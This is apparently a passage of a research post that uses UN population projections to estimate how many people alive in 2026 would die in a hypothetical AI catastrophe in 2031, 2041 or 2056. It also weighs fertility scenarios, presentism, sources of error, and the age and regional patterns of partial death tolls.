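About 3.9 billion of the people alive on 1 July 2056 will have been born after 1 July 2026. Adding the 6.0 billion people still alive from 2026 brings the exposed population to 9.9 billion.

### Counting the births

To count the people born between now and the catastrophe, we add up the projected births in each year and subtract the children who die before it strikes. In the UN series that Statistics Times reproduces, births change little from year to year, rising from 132.5 million in 2026 to a peak of 135.7 million in 2041, then falling to 129.0 million in 2056. According to INED's figures, more than a third of the babies born in 2026 are African.

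The simplified life table used for the survivors also gives the share of each group of births still alive. With 100,000 births a year for five years and no deaths, there would be 500,000 people aged 0 to 4. The table has 485,500, so 97.1% of the people born in the last five years are alive. For 2056, the calculation looks like this:

| Born (1 July to 1 July) | Births (millions) | Age on 1 July 2056 | Share alive | Alive on 1 July 2056 (millions) |
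|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2031 | 664.6 | 25–29 | 94.3% | 626 |
| 2031–2036 | 671.1 | 20–24 | 94.8% | 636 |
| 2036–2041 | 677.0 | 15–19 | 95.3% | 645 |
| 2041–2046 | 677.0 | 10–14 | 95.8% | 649 |
| 2046–2051 | 667.1 | 5–9 | 96.2% | 642 |
| 2051–2056 | 651.9 | 0–4 | 97.1% | 633 |
| Total | 4,008.7 | | | 3,832 |

The same method gives 645 million people born after today and alive in 2031, and 1,940 million in 2041. The UN-based numbers of people under 5 in 2031, under 15 in 2041 and under 30 in 2056 are 646 million, 1,949 million and 3,882 million. Compared with these, the life-table count is almost exact for 2031, 0.5% too low for 2041 and 1.3% too low for 2056. Letting death rates fall by 0.9% a year raises the 2056 count to about 3,850 million. Most of the remaining gap arises because the simplified table overestimates deaths among children and teenagers.

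The UN-based figures for 2041 and 2056 are estimates, so 2050 is a more direct test of the life-table method. For 2050, Liu's summary of UN totals gives 656 million people under 5, 1,969 million under 15 and 3,251 million under 25. The life-table method gives 650 million, 1,950 million and 3,218 million. Each is about 1% too low, so the counts below use the UN-based figures.

### Two counts that move apart

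| | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2031 | 1 July 2041 | 1 July 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors (millions) | 8,301 | 7,988 | 7,284 | 5,996 |
| People born since (millions) | 0 | 646 | 1,949 | 3,882 |
| Exposed population (millions) | 8,301 | 8,634 | 9,233 | 9,878 |
| People born since, as a share of the exposed population | 0% | 7% | 21% | 39% |

Over thirty years, the exposed population grows by 1.58 billion, while the number of people alive today who are still living falls by 2.31 billion. By 2056, the exposed population therefore includes 3.88 billion people born since 2026.

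For a catastrophe within five years, the choice of count hardly matters, because the two differ by only 8%. By 2041 the exposed population is 27% larger than the number of survivors, and by 2056 it is 65% larger. If the UN's projections hold, people born after today will outnumber survivors from about 2066.

The number of people born between now and the catastrophe grows by a nearly constant amount, about 129.5 million a year. Multiplying that figure by the number of years gives a total within 7 million of the correct one for all three dates. For a catastrophe twelve years away, the total is about 1.55 billion. The formula for the surviving share gives 7.50 billion survivors at that date, so the exposed population would be about 9.05 billion.

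The exposed population keeps growing mainly because the world is still young. Large generations of girls are reaching childbearing age, so births stay high even when each woman has fewer children. The UN Population Division attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79% of the growth up to 2054, to this effect, which demographers call population momentum. It expects the number of women aged roughly 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2.0 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s.

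### One catastrophe, two death tolls

If a catastrophe killed everyone on 1 July 2056, the death toll would be 6.00 billion counting only people who were already alive on 1 July 2026, and 9.88 billion counting everyone alive in 2056.

With a 1% chance of this catastrophe, the expected toll is 60 million deaths among people alive today and 99 million among everyone alive in 2056. The usual shortcut of multiplying the chance by eight billion gives 80 million, which is a third higher than the first figure and about a fifth lower than the second.

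Another easy mistake is to multiply the 2056 population by the surviving share. The result, 7.14 billion, is not the size of any group of people, because the share applies only to the 8.30 billion alive at the start.

Neither toll includes people who would have been born after 2056 without the catastrophe. Someone who thinks preventing those lives is also a loss would need a much larger number, which can't be calculated from population projections for 2056.

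### If fewer babies are born

Nearly everyone alive today who will still be alive in 2056 has already been counted in a census or survey, but the people who will be born between now and then don't exist yet. Their number depends on the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates.

The UN also publishes low and high variants. They use the same death rates as the medium variant, but after a transition period women have half a child fewer or half a child more. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the population in the low variant peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053. It should still be close to that in 2056, and about 2.95 billion of those people would have been born since, 24% fewer than in the medium variant. That drop makes sense because half a child is a little under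 a quarter of the medium variant's fertility rate.

If the UN's high variant were as far above the medium variant as the low variant is below it, the population in 2056 would be about 10.8 billion. The UN's high-variant figure is probably somewhat higher, because the extra girls born in the 2030s would be having children by the 2050s.

Recent evidence suggests that births are running below the medium variant. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue this in *Terra Incognita*, a paper dated August 2026. They write in the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that "humanity is likely below replacement fertility". Replacement fertility is the rate at which each generation just replaces the one before. It is about 2.1 births per woman in rich countries, but they put it at about 2.20 for the world because more children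 die in poorer countries and the ratio of boys to girls at birth varies.

For 2026, the UN projects a fertility rate of 2.23. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick adjust for new birth registrations and get at most 2.19. If births are lower by the same proportion, about 130 million people would be born this year, 2.4 million fewer than the UN projects. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that 37 countries with recent data recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Those countries account for only about 18 million projected births, or 13% of the world's total, so their shortfall alone would lower the world total by 1.2%.

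*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* says that the gap of a few hundredths of a child is within measurement error. It adds that official figures probably overstate births in some African countries, which would make the true fertility rate even lower. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists a world fertility rate of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. The Census Bureau's estimate is as far above the UN's as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's is below it.

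The number of people born by 2056 depends less on this year's births than on fertility over the next three decades. The think tank AEI points out that the UN projects a rebound in birth rates in countries whose populations have already peaked, which is one reason the UN's totals are higher than Fernández-Villaverde's. He considers the low variant more likely. The UN doesn't expect a full recovery, though. For 24 countries with very low fertility and populations past their peak, it puts the chance of a return to 2.1 births per woman within thirty years at 0.1%.

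*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) also casts doubt on the rebound. Its machine-learning model, fitted to data up to 2023, projects fertility in 130 countries and territories to 2038. All 44 that start below 1.5 children per woman are still below that level in 2038, compared with 35 in the UN's projections. Fertility also falls below 1.5 in 14 of the 43 that start with moderately low fertility, twice as many as the UN projects. But the average difference from the UN's projections in those 43 is only about 0.1 children per woman, much less than the half a child that separates the low variant from the medium.

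The UN has revised its projections both up and down, so its record doesn't settle the matter. Its figure for the world population in 2100 rose from 9.1 billion in a 2004 projection to 10.9 billion in the 2012 edition, then fell from 11.2 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.2 billion in the 2024 edition. The United Nations (2024) said that birth rates in some countries were even lower than it had anticipated. The next edition, which Visic expects in July 2027, should show how much of the recent shortfall the UN accepts.

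Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056 if current trends continue. Births equal deaths at the peak, and the UN projects about 98 million deaths in 2056. If births fell steadily from 130 million a year now to 98 million in 2056, the population would reach 9.3 billion. For it to reach only nine billion, births would have to fall faster in the early years.

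| Path of births | Survivors in 2056 (billions) | People born since (billions) | Exposed population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far above the medium variant as the low variant is below it | 6.0 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| UN medium variant | 6.0 | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| Steady fall to 98 million a year | 6.0 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| UN low variant | 6.0 | 2.9 | 8.9 |

Future births can't change the number of survivors, because survivors are people already alive today. Errors in projected births matter only for the youngest of them, since the 331 million births between the start of 2024 and July 2026 are also projections. If those births are 1.8% too high, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's figure for 2026 would imply, the present population is about 6 million smaller than the UN projects. That lowers the number of survivors by about the same amount and changes the surviving share in 2056 by less than 0.02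 percentage points. In the UN's low variant, births fall further below the medium path from 2024 onwards, so the present population could be a few tens of millions smaller.

For a catastrophe in 2031, fertility makes little difference to either count. Even 10% fewer births over the five years would reduce the exposed population by 65 million, less than 1%.

### The moving cut-off

*Presentism* is the view that only people alive at the time of a decision matter morally. For a presentist, the people who count therefore change over time. In July 2031, they would include the 646 million children born since 2026, who would not have counted five years earlier.

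The table shows how this changes the count for a catastrophe on 1 July 2056. The last column gives the expected number of deaths that cutting the catastrophe's probability by one percentage point would prevent among people alive when the count is made.

| Count made on 1 July | People alive then (billions) | Still alive just before the catastrophe (billions) | Share still alive | Expected deaths prevented (millions) |
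|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.30 | 6.00 | 72% | 60 |
| 2031 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 77% | 66 |
| 2041 | 9.23 | 7.93 | 86% | 79 |
| 2056 | 9.88 | 9.88 | 100% | 99 |

The population of 2031 includes 636 million more people who will still be alive in 2056 than the population of 2026 does. The additional people are all children born in those five years. People who die between 2026 and 2031 don't affect the difference, because the 2026 count already left them out.

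This can be a problem for plans that take a long time to work. Suppose a presentist funder will pay up to $1,000 for each expected death it prevents. A research programme costs $6.3 billion and would lower the probability of the 2056 catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. In 2026 the funder counts 6.0 million expected deaths prevented, worth $6.0 billion, and rejects the programme. In 2031 it would count 6.6 million, worth $6.6 billion, and accept. But if the research takes thirty years, a programme started in 2031 would finish in 2061, five years too late to prevent the catastrophe.

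The moving cut-off can also change which of two plans looks better. Suppose one plan cuts the risk of a catastrophe in 2041 by one percentage point, and another cuts the risk of one in 2056 by 1.2 points. Judged in 2026, the plan for 2041 is better, preventing 72.8 million expected deaths compared with 72.0 million. Judged in 2031, the plan for 2056 is slightly better, preventing 79.6 million compared with 79.2 million. A funder who had spent five years on the first plan would then want to switch, even though neither risk had changed.

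Such reversals should be rare, since this one happens only if the cut in the 2056 risk is about 1.19 to 1.21 times the cut in the 2041 risk. The bigger problem is rejecting slow programmes that would later seem worthwhile, because the value of preventing a 2056 catastrophe rises by 11% in five years and by 32% in fifteen.

A presentist could reply that there is nothing wrong with this change, because the children born by 2031 exist by then and have claims that nobody had in 2026. But the change is predictable, which is a problem for this reply. In 2026 the funder already knows that about 665 million babies are likely to be born over the next five years, and that it will care about them once they are born.

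Counting everyone who would be alive at the catastrophe, from the beginning, makes the plans consistent, because each percentage point cut from the probability of a 2056 catastrophe then prevents 99 million expected deaths whenever the decision is made. But it means giving up presentism. Keeping the 2026 cut-off forever would also make the plans consistent, but in 2041 it would give no weight to 1.95 billion living people, the oldest of them almost 15.

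## How far the count could be wrong

The surviving shares of 96%, 88% and 72% depend on the number of people alive at each age, current death rates, and how those rates will change. Ordinary errors in these inputs would probably move the share by about 0.2 percentage points for 2031, 1 point for 2041 and 3 points for 2056, where one point is 83 million people. A very deadly pandemic or a major medical advance could move it much further.

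The effects below come from rerunning the simplified life table with different inputs, starting from death rates that fall by 0.9% a year.

### The starting population

Many countries have not held a census for a long time. The UN Population Division has a census or population register from 2019 or later for 114 of its 237 countries and areas, and those 114 have 54% of the world's people. For another 23, including Nigeria (2006), Ethiopia (2007) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (1984), the last census it could use was before 2009.

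Censuses also miss people. Some countries measure this with a post-enumeration survey, a smaller second count soon after the census, but the UN has such surveys for only 320 of the 1,910 censuses it uses. For the rest, it uses a model to predict the error from schooling, income and child mortality. Censuses are especially likely to miss young children, so the UN estimates their number from the number of women and the birth and death rates.

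Estimates of the world total still agree fairly well. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) gives the UN's estimate for 2023 as 8,045 million and the US Census Bureau's as 7,979 million, a gap of 0.8%. The Overpopulation Project, a campaign group, points out that the 2024 edition of the UN's projections put the mid-2024 population 43 million higher than the 2022 edition had.

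An error spread evenly over all ages doesn't change the surviving share. Suppose the true number of people at every age is 1 + u times the count, and r(a) is the survival ratio for age group a. Then

s(t) = sum of (1 + u) × N(a) × r(a) / sum of (1 + u) × N(a)

and the 1 + u cancels. If the UN has missed 1% of people at every age, the present population is 83 million larger and there will be 60 million more survivors in 2056, but the share is still 72.2%.

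If the missing people are younger or older than average, the share does change:

change in share = m / (P + m) × (s_m − s)

P is the counted population, m is the number of people missing from it, and s_m is the share of those missing people who would survive. For example, if the UN's count leaves out 5% of children under 5, about 34 million children are missing. About 97% of them would be alive in 2056, compared with 72% of everyone else, so including them would raise the overall surviving share by 0.1 percentage points.

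A large error in one country's population estimate would also have little effect on the result. Nigeria's 1991 census lowered estimates of its population by almost 30%, according to the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review of population forecasting. A similar correction today in a young country of 240 million would remove about 70 million people from the world total and lower the share of people alive today who would still be alive in 2056 by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

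### Rural people missing from population maps

One recent study raised the possibility of a much bigger undercount. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) tested five maps that estimate how many people live in each small square of the world. It compared the maps with the number of people that dam authorities reported moving out of 307 areas in 35 countries before flooding them. The maps showed 53% to 84% fewer people than the authorities reported.

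Because all five maps had the same bias, Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspected that it came from the national censuses the maps all use. They asked whether the UN's world total could be missing a significant part of the population. They cited Paraguay's 2012 census, which may have missed a quarter of the country's people.

Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) replied in *Billions uncounted?* that, taken literally, the result would mean 1 to 2.6 billion uncounted people. They multiplied the 2010 rural population of 3.24 billion by biases of 32% and 80%. Strictly, the numbers would be even higher, because if 3.24 billion is 32% too low, the true figure is 4.76 billion and 1.5 billion people are missing.

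Koebe and colleagues think the maps' errors come mostly from putting people in the wrong place. Mapmakers start with a census total for a large area and use satellite images to decide where in that area people live. If a small village doesn't show up in the images, the map typically places its people in the nearest larger settlement. Koebe and colleagues also point out that some people leave long before a dam is finished. At Brombachsee in Germany, the project took almost 30 years, and the authorities bought the settlements soon after it began. A map from a few years before completion would correctly show nobody there, yet the study would count this as an error.

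A second reply comes from a team that includes some of the mapmakers. According to WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, most of the differences between the maps disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. WorldPop makes one of the five maps, so it has an interest in the result, but the explanation fits how the maps work. For three of the five, Láng-Ritter and colleagues used versions scaled to match UN national totals, so anyone missing from a valley must appear elsewhere in the same country. An error in the valley therefore isn't evidence that the national total is wrong.

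The UN also checks its population figures against vaccination records, school enrolment and voter rolls, which makes an undercount of a billion or more hard to believe. Smaller undercounts in some countries are likely.

Missing a billion people in the count would affect the number of survivors far more than the share of people who survive. Rural populations in poor countries tend to be young, so the uncounted people's surviving share in 2056 might be five points above average. In that case, there would be about 770 million more survivors, but the overall share would rise by only half a point. A more realistic error is 2% of the world's people, with a surviving share ten points above or below average, which would change the 2056 share by 0.2 points.

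### Current death rates

Data on deaths are worse than data on population. When the UN prepared its 2024 edition, countries with nearly complete death registration had supplied data by age and sex covering only 35% of the world's deaths in 2020. For 2023 the share was 1%, mainly because many countries had not yet reported. In 117 countries, the records are too sparse or unreliable to give death rates at every age, so the UN fits standard life tables to what it knows about child and adult mortality, or, for nine of those countries, child mortality alone.

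Death rates among the very old are particularly hard to measure because people often overstate their age, which makes the rates look lower than they are. The UN adjusts for this where it can.

If the UN's estimates for the 65% of deaths that lack complete records were all 8% too low, its estimate of the world's death rate would be about 5% too low. The true surviving share would then be lower than estimated by 0.2 percentage points in 2031, 0.4 in 2041 and 0.7 in 2056. The real error is probably smaller, because mistakes in different countries partly cancel out.

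### Future death rates

The UN's past projections of world population have been accurate. Its projections for the year 2000, made from 1958 onwards, were off by 2.8% on average. The worst, from 1968, was 7% too high, according to the National Research Council. Our World in Data compared the UN's projections with more recent population estimates and found that most projections since 1968 were within 1% to 2% and none was off by more than 5%.

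But a projection can be close on total population and still be wrong about the number of survivors, because errors in births and deaths can offset each other. In the National Research Council's analysis, mistaken fertility trends explained three to four times as much of the error in countries' projected populations as mistaken mortality trends did, but only mortality affects how many people alive today will survive.

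The UN's past projections were within 2% in every major region for people of roughly working age who were already born when the UN made them. The errors for people already born were largest among the old. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN expected 12% too few people aged 80 or over, because death rates fell faster than it had assumed. If it is making the same mistake for the whole world, about 377 million people alive today will be 80 or over in 2041, compared with 332 million in the simplified table, and the surviving share will be half a percentage point higher.

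Life expectancy forecasts have sometimes been too optimistic. In sub-Saharan Africa, life expectancy was almost five years lower than 20-year projections had assumed, partly because of HIV/AIDS. In the former Soviet Union, it stayed between 67.5 and 69.5 years from 1970 until the late 1990s, although every projection in that period had it rising.

If death rates stayed at their 2026 level, the 2056 share would be about 2.5 points lower, as the earlier comparison showed. If they fell by 1.8% a year instead of 0.9%, the share would be higher by about the same amount. The average decline worldwide is unlikely to be that far from 0.9% a year, because most large countries would have to deviate in the same direction at once.

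We can convert the UN's 80% and 95% uncertainty ranges for life expectancy into ranges for the surviving share. With frozen death rates, life expectancy in 2054 would be 3.6 years lower than projected. If the error builds up steadily, each year of error in that projection therefore changes the 2056 share by about 0.7 percentage points.

The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which runs the Global Burden of Disease study, also publish world population projections. According to a UN summary quoted by the blogger endtropy in *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results*, their projections and the UN's agree on the world total until about 2050. By 2100 the UN projects 10.2 billion people, the Wittgenstein Centre 9.9 billion and IHME, in its 2020 projections, 8.8 billion. The agreement on the total is reassuring, but it doesn't prove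 that the three agree on deaths. They also share some data. For instance, the UN's death rates draw on a few life tables from the Global Burden of Disease study.

A 1998 World Bank projection gives a more direct check. The Bank expected about half of the people then alive to still be living 52 years later, in 2050. That is close to the result for today's population, about half of whom will be alive after 50 years.

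### Pandemics and wars

COVID-19 shows roughly how much a disaster before the AI catastrophe could change the count. The UN attributes 18.5 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected without the pandemic) to it up to the end of 2023, equal to 0.22% of the present population. Even if a pandemic of that size killed only people alive today, just before the catastrophe, it would lower the share of them still alive when the catastrophe struck by about 0.2 percentage points.

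An earlier pandemic would lower the share less, because some of its victims would have died before the catastrophe anyway. The table shows how many deaths in 2026 would lower the share at each date by one percentage point.

| Who dies in 2026 | By 2031 (millions) | By 2041 (millions) | By 2056 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly old people | 110 | 185 | 400 |
| A cross-section of the population | 86 | 95 | 115 |
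| Adults aged 20 to 39 | 84 | 86 | 93 |

The first row assumes that a disease raises the risk of death by the same percentage for everyone aged 5 or older. Only about a fifth of its victims would otherwise have lived to 2056, so it would take 400 million deaths to lower the share still alive that year by one percentage point. A war that killed young adults would need fewer than a quarter as many deaths, because nearly 90% of its victims would otherwise have lived to 2056.

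Disasters on this scale have no precedent since 1950. In its 2024 edition, the UN counts 20.5 million deaths from conflict since then, about the same number from famine and 6.5 million from natural disasters. COVID-19 deaths bring the total to 66 million, or about 0.9 million a year. Doubling that rate to allow for today's larger population gives 54 million deaths over thirty years, which would lower the 2056 share by at most two-thirds of a percentage point.

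Smaller disasters can sharply lower a country's life expectancy while barely changing the world's population. Floods in Libya killed more than 13,000 people in 2023 and cut the country's life expectancy from 73.4 to 71.2 years, according to US Census Bureau figures in Tulsa Today's *Census Releases Population Estimates* (2026). That figure is a period life expectancy, which is calculated from a single year's death rates, and the deaths lowered the world's population by less than 0.0002%.

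### Better medicine

Medical progress could raise the surviving share by more than any of the data errors would change it. Here are three cases, each compared with the death rates the UN projects:

| | 1 July 2031 | 1 July 2041 | 1 July 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN-based share | 96.2% | 87.7% | 72.2% |
| Death rates 20% lower from July 2026 | 96.9% | 89.5% | 75.1% |
| Death rates halved from July 2035 | 96.2% | 90.1% | 79.4% |
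| Death rates of healthy 20-year-olds for everyone from July 2035 | 96.2% | 92.6% | 91.6% |

A 20% cut in death rates equals about 25 years of the progress the UN expects, happening all at once. It adds about three years to life expectancy and leaves about 240 million more people alive in 2056. Among people now aged 60 to 64, the share alive in 2041 rises from 70% to 75%.

If death rates halved in a single day in 2035, the drop would equal 77 years of normal progress. About 600 million more of the people alive today would still be alive in 2056, but only 200 million more in 2041, because the lower rates would have applied for just six years by then.

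The last case uses Bostrom's risk of death after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400 a year. He expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing, and he calls such treatments "realistic and imminent" once it guides research. He doesn't say when they would reach patients. He also considers a weaker case in which ageing remains untreated and people gain only 20 years. Even that would require cutting death rates in the simplified table by roughly 80%, so halving them is cautious by his standards.

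Even a halving by 2035 is doubtful, because researchers have to test new treatments, companies have to manufacture them, and health systems have to deliver them, often to old people in poor countries. Delivery can be uneven. HIV drugs came into wide use in rich countries in the 1990s, but in 2022 only about 24% of adults with HIV in the Republic of the Congo were receiving them, according to the UN. But coverage can be high even in a poor country such as Malawi, where 86% of men and 99% of women with HIV were on treatment.

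If a treatment that halved death rates reached only half of the world's people, chosen at random, the gain in 2056 would be 3.6 points instead of 7.2. In practice, the treatment might reach rich countries first. Their populations are older, so more of the early gain would go to people who would still die before 2056.

### Fast AI progress affects both the date and the death rates

Catastrophe dates and medical scenarios are linked, so they can't be combined freely. The AI progress that could halve death rates by 2035 could also bring an early catastrophe, which would leave little time for better medicine to save lives. Even if AI halved death rates everywhere in July 2029, the share of today's population still alive in July 2031 would be only about 0.75 percentage points higher.

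If AI progress is slow, a catastrophe in 2056 is more likely to follow decades of ordinary medical progress, in which case about 72% of people alive today would still be alive when it struck. The 79% figure requires AI to transform medicine by 2035 and the catastrophe to come two decades later. That could happen if, for example, governments allowed medical AI but held back more dangerous systems for twenty years.

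The link between medical progress and the catastrophe's date can noticeably change the count. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that death rates will halve in 2035. If they treat this as unrelated to the catastrophe's date, their average surviving share for 2056 is 75.8%. But if every future with rapid medical progress also has an early catastrophe, the right figure for 2056 is 72.2%, a difference of 300 million people. Choosing a few consistent scenarios, each with its own date and death rates, is better than varying the two separately.

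### The errors ranked

The table ranks the errors by their effect on the 2056 share. If the ordinary errors, marked with a plus-or-minus sign, are independent, they combine to about 0.2 percentage points in 2031, 0.8 in 2041 and 2.6 in 2056.

| Source of error | Change by 2031 (points) | Change by 2041 (points) | Change by 2056 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the death rates of healthy 20-year-olds from 2035 | 0 | +4.9 | +19.4 |
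| Death rates halve in 2035 | 0 | +2.4 | +7.2 |
| Death rates are 20% lower from 2026 | +0.7 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Death rates stop falling, or fall twice as fast | ±0.1 | ±0.7 | ±2.5 |
| A pandemic ten times as deadly as COVID-19 strikes just before the date | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Current death rates are 5% too low or too high | ±0.2 | ±0.4 | ±0.7 |
| A pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 strikes just before the date | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
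| The count misses 2% of people, who are younger or older than average | under ±0.1 | ±0.1 | ±0.2 |
| The count misses the same percentage of people at every age | 0 | 0 | 0 |

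## Catastrophes that kill only part of the population

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the exposed population in 2056 would kill 988 million people, but how many of them are alive today depends on which ages and regions it hit hardest. In the three examples below, between 320 million and 980 million of them are alive today.

### The formula

To count deaths among people alive today, we multiply the number of survivors of each age in each region by the proportion of them that the catastrophe kills, then add up the results:

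deaths among today's people = sum over all ages a and regions g of S(a,g) × k(a,g)

S(a,g) is the number of survivors of age a living in region g just before the catastrophe, and k(a,g) is the proportion of them killed. If k is 1 for every age and region, the sum is the total number of survivors.

Multiplying the total death toll by the survivors' share of the exposed population, which is 61% in 2056, gives the same answer as the sum if the chance of being killed doesn't depend on age or region. If it does, this shortcut is right only when survivors and people born since happen to face the same average risk.

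Age matters so much because the survivors in 2056 are exactly the people aged 30 and over. Suppose people under 30 are r times as likely to be killed as people aged 30 and over. The share of the dead who were alive in 2026 is then

1 / (1 + 0.65r)

When the catastrophe strikes, there would be 0.65 people born after today for every person alive today who is still living. If both groups are equally likely to die (r = 1), 61% of the dead would be people alive today. For the dead to split evenly between the two groups, people under 30 would have to be about one and a half times as likely to die as everyone else.

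### Whom past pandemics killed

COVID-19 mostly killed the old. *Estimating the COVID-19 infection fatality ratio accounting for seroreversion using statistical modelling* pools data from the first wave and estimates that about 0.01% of infected people aged 5 to 9 died, as did 0.07% of those aged 30 to 34, close to 1% of those in their early sixties and more than 15% of those over 90. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income*, found a similarly steep rise in New York City in spring 2020, from 0.06% of infected people aged 18–45 to 4.7% of those over 75.

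Nearly half of the people killed by the 1918 influenza were between 20 and 40, and people under 65 accounted for more than 99% of excess influenza deaths, according to *1918 Influenza*. Their share was only 36% in the 1957 pandemic and 48% in the 1968 pandemic. Influenza usually has a U-shaped death curve, high for the very young and the very old. In 1918 the curve had a third peak in the middle, giving it a W shape. *Human determinants of age-dependent patterns of death from infection*, a review of many infectious diseases, describes this as the only known example of a W-shaped curve.

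In the 1918 influenza pandemic, old people died at unusually high rates in some places but not in others. In Saint Joseph, Missouri, people aged 65 and over were the only age group whose death rate from pneumonia and influenza fell below its usual level, according to *Influenza activity in Saint Joseph, Missouri 1910-1923*. But in the Colombian department of Boyacá, the excess death rate was highest among children under 5, followed by people over 60 and then adults aged 25 to 29. It was lowest at ages 5 to 14 and 50 to 59, according to *The 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic in Boyacá, Colombia*.

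### Three invented catastrophes

Each of these catastrophes strikes on 1 July 2056 and kills 10% of the exposed population. The number of people at each age comes from the simplified life table with falling death rates, scaled to the UN-based totals.

The even catastrophe kills 10% of people at every age.

The catastrophe that mostly kills the old follows COVID-19's age pattern, with the risk rising by about 60% for every five years of age after 50. If everyone alive in 2056 caught a disease as deadly as COVID-19 was in its first wave, about 98 million people, or 1%, would die. Multiplying every risk by ten wouldn't bring deaths to 10%, because people over 85 would then have a risk above 100%. So in this example everyone aged 85 or over dies, and everyone else faces about eleven times the COVID-19 risk.

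The third catastrophe kills 17% of people under 40, about 3.4% of those aged 40 to 64 and nobody aged 65 or over. It is loosely modelled on the 1918 flu pandemic. About 44% of its victims are in their twenties and thirties, close to the "nearly half" in 1918, but it is harder on schoolchildren than the pandemic was.

| Age in 2056 | People (millions) | Killed, even (millions) | Killed, mostly old (millions) | Killed, mostly young (millions) |
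|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 3,882 | 388 | 8 | 668 |
| 30–39 | 1,265 | 127 | 12 | 218 |
| 40–64 | 2,962 | 296 | 155 | 102 |
| 65–79 | 1,247 | 125 | 357 | 0 |
| 80 and over | 522 | 52 | 456 | 0 |
| Total | 9,878 | 988 | 988 | 988 |
| Of whom alive in 2026 | 5,996 | 600 | 980 | 320 |
| Share alive in 2026 | 61% | 61% | 99% | 32% |

Multiplying the total toll by 61% would give 600 million deaths among people alive today in all three cases. That is 380 million too few when the victims are mostly old and 280 million too many when they are mostly young. If each catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, the expected deaths among people alive today are 6.0 million in the first case, 9.8 million when the victims are mostly old, and 3.2 million when they are mostly young.

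The 32% depends on two choices that the 1918 evidence only partly supports. If children aged 5 to 14 had the same low risk as people aged 40 to 64, the share would be 40%. If instead people over 64 were as vulnerable as those under 40, it would be 48%. With both changes, the pattern is more like Boyacá's and the share is 56%, not far from the even case. Even the 1918 influenza is therefore a weak precedent for a disaster that mostly kills people born after today. Its deaths peaked among young adults on both sides of age 30, so in 2056 about half of the victims in that peak would be people alive today.

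An AI catastrophe need not resemble a pandemic, and nobody knows what its age pattern would be. The pattern matters much less if the catastrophe comes sooner. If the risks by age were those of the third catastrophe, scaled to kill 10% of the population, people alive today would make up 88% of the dead in 2031 and 66% in 2041. If the risk were the same at every age, they would make up 93% and 79%.

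### Regions

Risks can vary as much between places as between ages. In 1918, influenza killed 236 of every 1,000 people in Western Samoa and nobody in American Samoa, according to *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons. Compared with a global catastrophe, one confined to part of the world would kill a different mix of people alive today and people born later, even if it killed the same proportion at every age.

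The estimates below show how different the mix could be. They are rough because they use broad age groups instead of the UN's full tables. For each region, we apply the simplified life table to its 2026 population, raising death rates for sub-Saharan Africa and lowering them for Europe and Japan to fit their life expectancies. We ignore migration.

| Region | Population in 2026 (millions) | Aged 30 and over in 2056 (millions) | Under 30 in 2056 (millions) | Share aged 30 and over |
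|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,280 | 44% |
| India | 1,480 | 1,100 | 590 | 65% |
| China | 1,413 | 950 | 270 | 78% |
| Europe | 743 | 490 | 200 | 71% |
| Japan | 122 | 78 | 20 | 80% |
| World | 8,301 | 5,996 | 3,882 | 61% |

For three of the regions, the number of people under 30 is the projected total population minus the people aged 30 or older. Intelpoint's *By 2054 India is projected to remain the world’s most populous country* gives UN projections of 1.69 billion people in India and 1.22 billion in China for 2054, which is close enough to 2056 for this purpose. Wilton Park's *Demographic trends and why they matter* (2025) gives 2.1 billion for sub-Saharan Africa in 2050, which should grow to nearly 2.3 billion by 2056. The European figure is the least certain because it depends on the assumption that births average about 10% below their recent level.

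Japan's official projections can be used to check these estimates. Its number of under-30s is based on the 746,000 births that the UN projects for 2026, with a gradual decline after that. Adding the two groups gives about 98 million people in 2056. The official projection has the population falling below 100 million by that year, according to *Japan’s Population Projected to Fall to 87 Million in 2070*. An older official projection, summarised by FPCJ (2017), has the number of children under 15 falling below 10 million in 2056, which also fits.

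If a catastrophe killed 200 million people evenly across ages in China, about 156 million of the dead would be people alive today, compared with only about 88 million if it struck sub-Saharan Africa instead. Using the world average of 61% would give 121 million in both cases.

Sub-Saharan Africa would have about a third of all people born since but only a sixth of the survivors, partly because women there have more children. Pew Research Center reports that the UN projects 2.8 births per woman across Africa in 2050, down from 3.9 now. The other reason is population momentum. Africa's median age is 19.5, compared with 43.1 in Europe, according to Visic, so half of Africans are under 20 and have yet to have most of their children. According to Wilton Park's figures, the share of sub-Saharan Africans under 15 falls from 40% to 33% by 2050, but their number grows by 35%.

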